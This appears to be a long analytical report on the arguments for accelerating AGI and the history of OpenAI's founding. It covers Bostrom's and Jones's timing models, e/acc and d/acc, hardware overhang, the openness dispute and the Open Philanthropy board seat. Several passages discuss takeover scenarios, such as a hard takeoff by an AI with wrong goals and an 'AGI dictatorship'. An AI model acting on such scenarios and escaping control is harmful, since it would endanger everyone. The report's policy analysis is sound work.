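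Bostrom's later models separate developing AGI from deploying it. Researchers can learn much more about safety once they have the system to study, so he expects rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months and slower progress after that. A pause once the system exists would therefore improve safety more than an equally long pause today. He often finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years, and he summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Alexander's Plan C, in which the leading labs use their lead for alignment research, and it has the same weakness, since Bostrom admits that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors.

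He also points out that someone who is old, ill or poor has more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than someone who is young and comfortable. He does not think his models support any particular policy on their own.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Commenters on LessWrong objected that besides a long life for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait, so concern for parents and concern for children roughly cancel out. This seems fair, but nothing cancels out the wish for humanity to continue, which favours waiting and doesn't depend on accepting any longtermist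 theory.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so in this model another year of AI is worth the risk.

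As people get richer, more money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost and the gain are then equal. How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra money:

| Assumption | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money loses its value slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
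| Extra money loses its value faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% and people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The exercise is useful mainly for showing how much the answer changes when the inputs change slightly.

In Jones's second model, people face a single, immediate risk of extinction, and AI can improve medicine. With risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If AI made everyone infinitely rich, they should still accept only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much money can benefit them. But if AI brought 10% growth and also halved the death rate, they should accept 29%, because they would be risking their lives in return for longer ones. These results support Andreessen's claim about saving lives much better than his claims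 about abundance.

Putting more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk even further. In one version, where AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk is above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones compares AI now with no AI at all, whereas Bostrom compared arriving sooner with arriving later, which is why this looks like the opposite of Bostrom's 2003 result. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if safety work can reduce the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was optimal in some cases.

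Jones also finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). He starts from the usual estimates of how people value their lives, which imply that Americans would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Someone who accepts his case for taking risks should probably also accept his case for spending heavily to reduce them.

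### The will of the universe

The founders of e/acc start from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord rely on dissipative adaptation, an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
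2. Living things are good at this, and living things that copy themselves are better, so physics favours life and evolution.
3. Intelligence finds new sources of energy faster than evolution does, and markets direct resources to whatever finds them best.
4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations.

Conclusion: people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of intelligence, including AI.

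The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a claim about what nature tends to do cannot show what people ought to do without a claim about what is good. A reader commenting under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and carbon to younger living things. The doctor might be right about the chemistry, but the woman would still have good reason to want treatment.

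An accelerationist could reply that they value a larger and more intelligent civilisation, and use physics only to predict that one will come. That position is consistent, but it gives anyone who cares more about the people now alive no reason to change sides. The prediction isn't very secure either. Thermodynamics limits which changes can happen but does little to determine how fast they should go, and a forest fire releases energy far faster than the living forest did.

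Jezos and bayeslord's second argument is for variety. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that society should let people try many things at once. They argue that regulators reduce variety and work from models far too simple for something as chaotic as an economy. This is a reasonable argument against central planning, but it works badly for extinction. Selection improves a population because the failures die out and the others carry on, as competitors do when a company fails. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

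The *Notes* also dismiss the worry that machines might replace people without being conscious. Jezos and bayeslord think conscious minds would outcompete such "zombies", but they offer no evidence for this, only their assumption that consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a commentary on LessWrong, rightly treats the issue as a central point of disagreement. If Jezos and bayeslord are wrong, the great civilisation they hope for could have nobody in it to enjoy it.

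Andreessen names both men among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but he does not go as far as they do. He says the combination of technology and markets may be the most "pro-human" thing there is, and insists that the machines work for people.

### Spreading AI to prevent tyranny

Andreessen and the founders of e/acc both distrust central control. Andreessen borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so a central planner can never have enough of it. Jezos and bayeslord add that a hierarchy has no protection if the people at the top are corrupt. If a government allowed only a few approved labs to build powerful AI, whoever controlled those labs might control everyone else. Accelerationists would rather give AI to as many people as possible, so that nobody can dominate.

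People who fear AI should take this seriously, because a strict pause would need strict enforcement. Bostrom's 2026 list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a "strong control apparatus" that makes the future more totalitarian.

But this argument is mostly about who has AI, not how fast anyone should build it. A country could develop AI slowly and share it widely, or develop it quickly and leave the best systems with a handful of companies. Racing probably favours concentration, because the companies that can afford the most chips tend to win. Wide access also helps people who want to do harm. A balance of power can keep the peace when defending is about as easy as attacking, but releasing an engineered virus is much easier than stopping one.

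Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built his alternative around that problem in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay from November 2023 that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology is usually good and that delaying it is very harmful, but he thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unusual care. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he complains that too many plans on both sides give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will behave well.

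Buterin calls his position d/acc. The "d" stands for "defensive", or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential", and in a follow-up article (Buterin, 2025) he added "democratic". He wants to speed up technology that protects people without putting anyone in charge of them. Better air filters, for example, make an engineered virus less dangerous and are no use as a weapon. D/acc is close to the differential development that effective altruists favour, with more emphasis on avoiding concentrated power.

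D/acc avoids the worst problem with giving everyone AI, because effective defences would make wide access safer. Its implications for an AI company are less clear. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them, and a better general model helps with almost everything. Companies that just follow profit may also be slow to develop defensive technology, because people can benefit from it without paying. An air filter, for example, cleans the air for everyone in the room. D/acc gives governments and donors a sensible list of things to fund, but it provides no rule for when a lab should stop.

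### The rival who will build it anyway

Andreessen argues in a single passage of the manifesto that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals, making everyone worse off". He doesn't name China, though others who make this argument usually do. Amodei relies on a version of the argument when he rejects a complete halt to AI.

The argument assumes that the rival is able and willing to continue alone, that its AI would be worse for the world than one's own, and that one's own speed doesn't make the rival go faster. The last assumption is doubtful because companies learn from each other's results, and a government that sees its competitor racing has a good reason to race too. Each side can then use the other's speed to justify its own.

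The rival argument also depends on what the danger is. Who builds superintelligence first matters a great deal if the main danger is a dictator with an obedient one, but a rival's bad intentions hardly matter if nobody can make it obey, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is fairly easy, and they already had less reason to slow down.

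Supporters can reply that slowing down is still no use if rivals don't. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states, and that parties to an international agreement might cheat. He also describes how China and the United States could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle. The argument about rivals is a good objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak one to that sort of deal.

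### Starting early and going gradually

Sam Altman's argument for speed starts from the risks of AGI. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which he wrote in February 2023, he acknowledged that some people thought the risks were fictitious, but said that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". He wanted the company to release a series of gradually more powerful systems so that people and governments would have time to adapt and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes while the stakes were still low.

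Altman also argued that AGI should come soon. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, in which AGI would lead only gradually to something much more powerful. He reasoned that if AGI came early, developers might find it easier to coordinate and there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning a large stock of processing power that is available but not yet in use for the most capable AI.

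Delaying AGI could make the takeoff more sudden if chip production continues in the meantime. Suppose the first AGI needs a million chips to run, and the world has only a million. Its developer can run one copy and must wait for factories to make more chips. Now suppose AI developers stop for ten years while the chip industry carries on, and the world ends up with a hundred times as much processing power. Whoever then builds AGI could run a hundred copies on the first day.

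The LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman: Planning for AGI and beyond* shows some confusion about which delay creates an overhang. One commenter pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would not yet be using nearly as much processing power as they could. The overhang might then be largest for an early AGI. Another answered that Altman was thinking of a long halt, after which AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Altman's argument seems reasonable against a halt to AI research that does not restrict the chip industry, but it does not apply to a pause that also limits chips.

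Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hardware overhang argument altogether in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on their book's website. An AI that needed much of the world's processing power might be clever enough to design far more efficient AIs, so the takeoff could be sudden anyway. Training a model may also take many more chips than running it, and those chips become available once training ends. Their main objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and that building AIs earlier does not teach anyone how. Altman would disagree, since he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

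A year after the essay, Altman's efforts to raise money for AI chips made his argument harder to believe. In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion. That was 13 times the value of all chips sold worldwide in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would raise the full amount, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. If a chip shortage is what keeps the takeoff slow, Altman was working against the slow takeoff he said he wanted.

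Altman could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang, because capability would rise steadily if developers put each new chip to work on the best available model. This is only a partial answer, since chips that serve ordinary customers one day could run copies of an AGI the next. A larger supply of chips also helps everyone build AGI sooner without helping anyone understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the overhang argument was always an excuse. The chip plans are evidence that worry about an overhang was not guiding what Altman did, but they don't prove it was an excuse, since he may have changed his mind.

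The case for gradual release is less vulnerable to this criticism because it doesn't depend on starting early. A company can release its models in small steps and take longer over each one. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, then released it slowly in stages. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argues that this was already an example of the step-by-step approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

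Altman did write that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that OpenAI would change its plans if releasing models became too dangerous. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company that keeps pumping oil while promising to do an excellent job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future. The comparison is a little harsh, since Altman also called for independent audits and for governments to have insight into large training runs. But he gave no date or test that outsiders could use to tell when it was time to slow down.

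### What OpenAI's leaders have argued

Altman's 2023 essay is the best guide to which of these arguments OpenAI's leadership accepted. His main argument was for starting early and releasing gradually. Like Andreessen, he hoped for abundance, and he expected AGI to speed up science and "turbocharge" the economy. But he did not equate delaying AI with murder, as Andreessen did, or estimate how many people would die because of a delay.

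He made a mild version of the argument about tyranny, writing that wide access to AI would lead to "decentralized power". But he also wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything. People would mostly get access to models that the company kept and controlled, so power would be much less decentralized than his phrase suggests. Wide access was still a goal in 2026, when Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced a "third phase" for the company. They wanted to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities*.

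Altman's 2023 essay contains nothing like the argument from thermodynamics. He wrote that humanity should determine its own future, while the founders of e/acc don't object to something other than humanity inheriting it. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Nate Soares, among others, for reading drafts, so people who worried about extinction had seen his case for speed before it was published.

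Altman warned in the essay that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, but he did not give this as a reason to hurry. The argument for moving fast to beat rivals was older at OpenAI than the other arguments for speed, and in 2015 the rival was Google.

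## Why OpenAI was founded in 2015

Google bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, and Elon Musk did not trust Google with it. When he testified against OpenAI in April 2026, he recalled asking Google's co-founder, Larry Page, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk, Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Musk said that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He wanted to create the opposite of Google, and he thought that meant "an open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

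Musk was suing OpenAI when he told this story, but he is not the only source for it. The physicist Max Tegmark, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, describes Page accusing Musk of being "specieist" during a debate at a party in Napa. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the exchange Musk described to 2015. Musk gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial in January of that year, so the insult probably did not start his worries. But he did fear DeepMind, and told Greg Brockman in a February 2016 email that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

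That email is one of dozens that came out through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than anything the founders said in court a decade later, though both sides had reasons to publish the ones that helped their case.

### What the founders had read and heard

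Early in 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he described it as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that an AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, without being evil, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. His argument closely follows Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which he recommended as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

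Altman asked governments to regulate the technology in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which he published in the first week of March, according to Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). He wanted a new American agency that companies would periodically show what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from the outside world, and a person might have to approve each round of a program's self-improvement. Altman was not very optimistic that such rules would stop anything except accidents. He rejected the objection that regulation would let another country build the technology first, because American companies had a "huge head start".

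Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", so he already thought it mattered a great deal who developed advanced AI first. He thanked Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), Holden Karnofsky, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for reading drafts. People close to effective altruism had therefore discussed AI risk with Altman before he proposed a lab.

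Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who still worked for Google, had met many of the same circle in Puerto Rico that January. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, held a conference there for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers. *The Future of AI* (2015), the institute's booklet of guest biographies, also lists Bostrom, Toby Ord, Nate Soares, DeepMind's three founders, and Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project. It does not list Altman, Brockman or Amodei. The organisers kept the press out and forbade guests to share what others said without permission, so it's hard to know what Musk or Sutskever took from the conference. Musk made his $10 million gift to the institute that month, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

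### From a first email to a launch

Altman wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015 that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and put the technology in some sort of nonprofit so that it belonged to the world. The researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

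On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed version of the future that he thought was the safest. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". He proposed five governors: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the effective altruist donor Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever this was not obvious. Altman also had a letter about regulation ready, but wanted to hold it back until the lab was running. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

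By 20 November the plan had changed from five governors to a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would choose two outsiders later. Altman also proposed the plan's most concrete safety measure, a bylaw under which nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent. He planned to mention it in the researchers' contracts. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI republished this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) to show that Musk had doubted the nonprofit from the start, but did not say whether it ever adopted the bylaw.

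Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

The founders launched OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Their announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, said they wanted to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that AI should be an extension of individual human wills. It said human-level AI could do society enormous good, or enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention extinction or regulation.

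| Plan in 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit owns the technology | Carried out at the launch; OpenAI added a capped-profit company in 2019 |
| Musk, Gates, Omidyar, Moskovitz and Altman govern it | Dropped; Altman and Musk became co-chairs |
| The board must approve the release of dangerous technology | Unclear |
| Researchers share in Y Combinator's profits | Carried out for the founding team |
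| Donors provide $1 billion | The nonprofit had raised roughly $135 million by March 2024 |
| OpenAI publishes its research and shares any patents | Followed at first, then less and less |

The $135 million figure comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), which puts Musk's share at less than $45 million. OpenAI did warn in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in its first few years.

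The wording of the launch text is weak evidence of what the founders believed, because they also used it to recruit. Musk told Altman that its "whole point" was to attract top talent. Their private emails are stronger evidence. Altman was pitching to Musk, a rich man who feared AI, but he had published the same fear months earlier.

The researchers' pay suggests that many of them believed in the project too. Brockman first offered $175,000 a year. Wojciech Zaremba joined even though, according to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered him about $1.25 million a year. But OpenAI also competed on money. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000. The founding team also received 0.25% of Y Combinator stock, which made their financial sacrifice smaller than their salaries alone suggest. Brockman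 estimated that about half that amount of stock could eventually be worth $750,000.

### The dispute over openness

OpenAI's founders wanted many people to have AI so that nobody could use it to dominate everyone else. The journalist Steven Levy asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would hold back the occasional bad actor, but that nobody could resist a single AI far more powerful than anything else. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it would "just be open source and useable by everyone".

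Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander criticized this plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about, because anyone who could control a superhuman AI would already have solved the hardest problem. Alexander instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests is faster, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the testing and switch on his own AI first.

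The argument depends on how suddenly AI improves and how hard it is to control. If it improves slowly and obeys its owners, many AIs will have similar strength, and Alexander agreed that sharing would then make the most sense. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond humans within weeks. That would leave little time for everyone to get their own AI, and little chance to correct one with the wrong goals.

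Alexander also doubted that a monopoly was as dangerous as the founders believed. A government would probably notice and break up a company that slowly became too powerful. An AI could defeat the US military before the government reacted only if takeoff were very fast. And if such an AI obeyed its owner, giving everyone the research would also arm Dr. Evil. This is a strong reply to Altman, although it relies a good deal on governments acting in time and not wanting the power for themselves.

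Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting, defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted the public to overwhelmingly oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. Publishing everything would let outsiders see what a company was doing, which matters if the company is the danger. But people can inspect a project without a copy of its code, and that kind of transparency would not help Dr. Amoral.

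Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good for present and future generations. According to the abstract, as excerpted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), sharing source code and scientific results could tighten the AI race so much that a developer could not win it while using any safety method. Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* (August 2016) that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Open Philanthropy also had doubts about it.

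Alexander's essay reached OpenAI through its main rival, DeepMind. On 2 January 2016 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, emailed Musk a link to it and warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Earlier releases of the email hid the sender's name, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis had a commercial reason to dislike a competitor that gave its research away, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

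Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He wrote that it would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the fruits of AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup".

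Sutskever's answer works only if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close to advanced AI. A hard takeoff would give little warning, and by then the reckless developer would already have access to years of published research. His plan makes more sense if AI improves gradually, but Alexander objected less to openness in that case.

OpenAI published Sutskever's email in March 2024 as evidence that Musk understood that its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The email is good evidence of what Musk knew by January 2016, but it doesn't show that donors or recruits knew. Weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Still, the founders were already considering limits on sharing in OpenAI's early days. Altman's June 2015 plan left open which work to share, and when *Wired* asked in March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer saying it might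 be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

The mission statement changed in the same direction. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day, copies the launch text, in which OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has "as possible" instead of "as is possible safely". By the time it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI was promising to distribute "AGI's benefits" widely rather than AI itself. People can receive the benefits of a machine that somebody else controls, so the new promise did much less to prevent a concentration of power.

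### Testing the argument for building

Altman's argument for founding a lab, in his email of 25 May, depends on three premises: that AI is inevitable, that it matters who builds it first, and that his group would build it better than Google.

Altman was probably right that nobody could stop AI forever, but his argument needed a stronger claim, that no one could delay it long enough to make it safer. In March he had thought that superhuman AI was probably decades away and that regulation could slow some developers down, which would have left time to try. He also believed he could recruit many of the 50 best researchers, and Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that the missing ingredient was powerful ideas, which "are produced by top people". If a few dozen people mattered that much, their choice of work could change when superhuman AI arrived. The founders treated that date as fixed even though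 they were about to bring it forward. Sutskever's view does not prove that a delay was possible, since Google would have had to agree to it or be required to by law.

Musk had a much shorter timetable. He thought that DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind did not build one in that time, but this was the likely outcome if the chance was only a little over 10%, so his guess was not necessarily foolish. His estimate made waiting for governments look reckless. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk said he had explained his fears to President Obama in 2015.

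The claim that it matters who builds AGI has more support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an increasing lead, according to ABC News. A builder could use that lead to dominate others or to test its systems more carefully. The founders feared domination most, a fear that makes sense only if someone can control AGI. Altman testified that they started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to Fortune (2026).

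OpenAI's retreat from openness also made it more like Google, the company it was meant to replace. If OpenAI reached AGI first and kept the science to itself, it alone would hold the most powerful AI in the world, which is what the founders had feared Google would do. The public would have to rely on the nonprofit and its board. By September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman were worried that Musk himself might end up with an "AGI dictatorship".

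OpenAI's founders had very little evidence that they would be better builders than DeepMind. DeepMind's founders had attended the same safety conference as Musk, and Hassabis understood the dangers of openness well enough to lecture Musk about them. Nando de Freitas, a former senior DeepMind researcher, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder (2024). He said DeepMind had opened its labs to Musk and the others, and that they had abused this. De Freitas was defending his old colleagues, but the emails contain no example of DeepMind being careless about safety.

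OpenAI's best claim to being the more responsible lab was its nonprofit structure. A nonprofit has no shareholders to demand a product, whereas DeepMind belonged to a company that did. This difference was real in 2015, but it would last only as long as OpenAI could afford it, and three weeks before the launch Musk had already suggested adding an ordinary company. In 2026 he still argued that AI must be kept from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. Any new lab can claim to be more responsible than the existing ones, and Anthropic's founders later made much the same argument about OpenAI.

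Even if all three premises are true, founding a lab can make things worse by speeding up the race. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the online community around LessWrong, made this objection once OpenAI had become a credible competitor. It argued that a close rival would make DeepMind more dangerous than it was on its own, and that OpenAI's published results would help other companies that might care less about safety.

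Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that Google, working alone, would build an AGI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI would be twice as safe, at 10%, and has a 30% chance of finishing first. If competition changes nothing else, founding OpenAI lowers the overall risk to

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But if the race makes each company cut corners, so that both are a quarter more dangerous, the risk becomes

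0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 25% = 21.25%

With these numbers, OpenAI does harm if the race makes both companies more than about 18% more dangerous. The founders made no such estimate in the released emails. Brockman hoped that OpenAI could enter the field as a "neutral group" and turn attention to humanity winning rather than any one company. But OpenAI was already in a bidding war with DeepMind on the day it launched, and ten weeks later Musk was calling for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. People in the field had told Alexander that competition was heating up before OpenAI arrived, so the founders did not create the race, but they do seem to have intensified it almost at once.

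### A reason to build, from a fear of extinction

In early 2015, Altman warned that superhuman AI might kill everyone. By the end of the year, he was co-chair of a lab that planned to build it. He could still believe in the danger because, once he decided that AI was inevitable, his fear became a reason to build it first. The worse he thought Google would be, the stronger that reason became. Alexander understood this reasoning and found it frightening. He called OpenAI "an act of desperation", in which Dr. Good takes a large gamble to get ahead and leave some time for safety research.

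Like many effective altruists, the founders feared that AI could cause human extinction, and they had read some of the same work. But they did not compare a new lab with other ways of spending a billion dollars, or estimate how much it would reduce the risk. Effective altruists disagreed about how open AI research should be, and many of them would have preferred more donations to safety research like the one Musk made in January 2015.

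Accelerationists would recognise Altman's hope that distributing AI widely would prevent tyranny, but few would have supported his call for a new regulatory agency. He wanted to move quickly because Google was ahead. He did not argue in these emails that delay would cause deaths or that faster technology was good in itself.

By this report's test, the founding was at least partly ideological. People who only wanted to get rich would have been unlikely to choose a nonprofit, and researchers turned down better-paid jobs to join it. Rivalry is harder to separate from belief, since Musk's dislike of Page and his fear of what Page might do with AI both gave him reason to help start the lab. Effective altruism played little formal role. The launch announcement did not list Moskovitz among the donors, and the movement did not fund OpenAI until 2017.

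## The Open Philanthropy grant, the board seats and the Charter

Effective altruists gained a formal say in running OpenAI in March 2017, fifteen months after its launch. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication, explains the terms.

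The $30 million was roughly a fifth of the about $135 million the nonprofit had raised by March 2024. OpenAI says donors other than Elon Musk gave a little over $90 million, which would make Open Philanthropy's share of that about a third. The foundation received no equity in return.

When OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, the foundation proposed general support together with a "partnership". It expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the money. Effective altruists still argue about this strategy of steering AI labs.

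Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that employed top researchers, was advancing the field, and was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted this description. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was probably the only one of the two where a donor could get a board seat.

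The foundation expected readers to wonder why it was giving OpenAI so much more than groups that worked only on AI risk. Part of its answer was an expected value argument. It was willing to spend a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence over events than any organisation that studied the risks without building anything.

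Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for intensive analysis of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research. None of this would have slowed OpenAI down, and better basic research might well have sped it up. The published plan set no limit on the size of OpenAI's models and no conditions for delaying a release.

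Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on openness. It thought distributing AI widely might either reduce the risks or increase them. By March 2017 it knew of no remaining clear disagreement, because OpenAI had since written that it expected to create formal processes for keeping dangerous technologies private. Ilya Sutskever had told his co-founders much the same thing in January 2016, so OpenAI's leaders had moved towards the foundation's position before it had any power over them.

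### A shared house

Karnofsky already knew several people at OpenAI very well. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of the lab's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela.

These ties created an obvious conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the most important labs. If Amodei and Christiano were among those advisers, two OpenAI employees helped persuade their housemate's foundation to fund their employer. The foundation also talked to other labs and to safety organisations, and few people who knew the field well in 2017 would have left OpenAI off the list. But it would have been hard for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI impartially, and it became harder. A *Wall Street Journal*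 report carried by To Vima says that Greg Brockman recruited Daniela to OpenAI the year after she married Karnofsky. Karnofsky, a director of the nonprofit, was then the husband of one manager and the brother-in-law of another.

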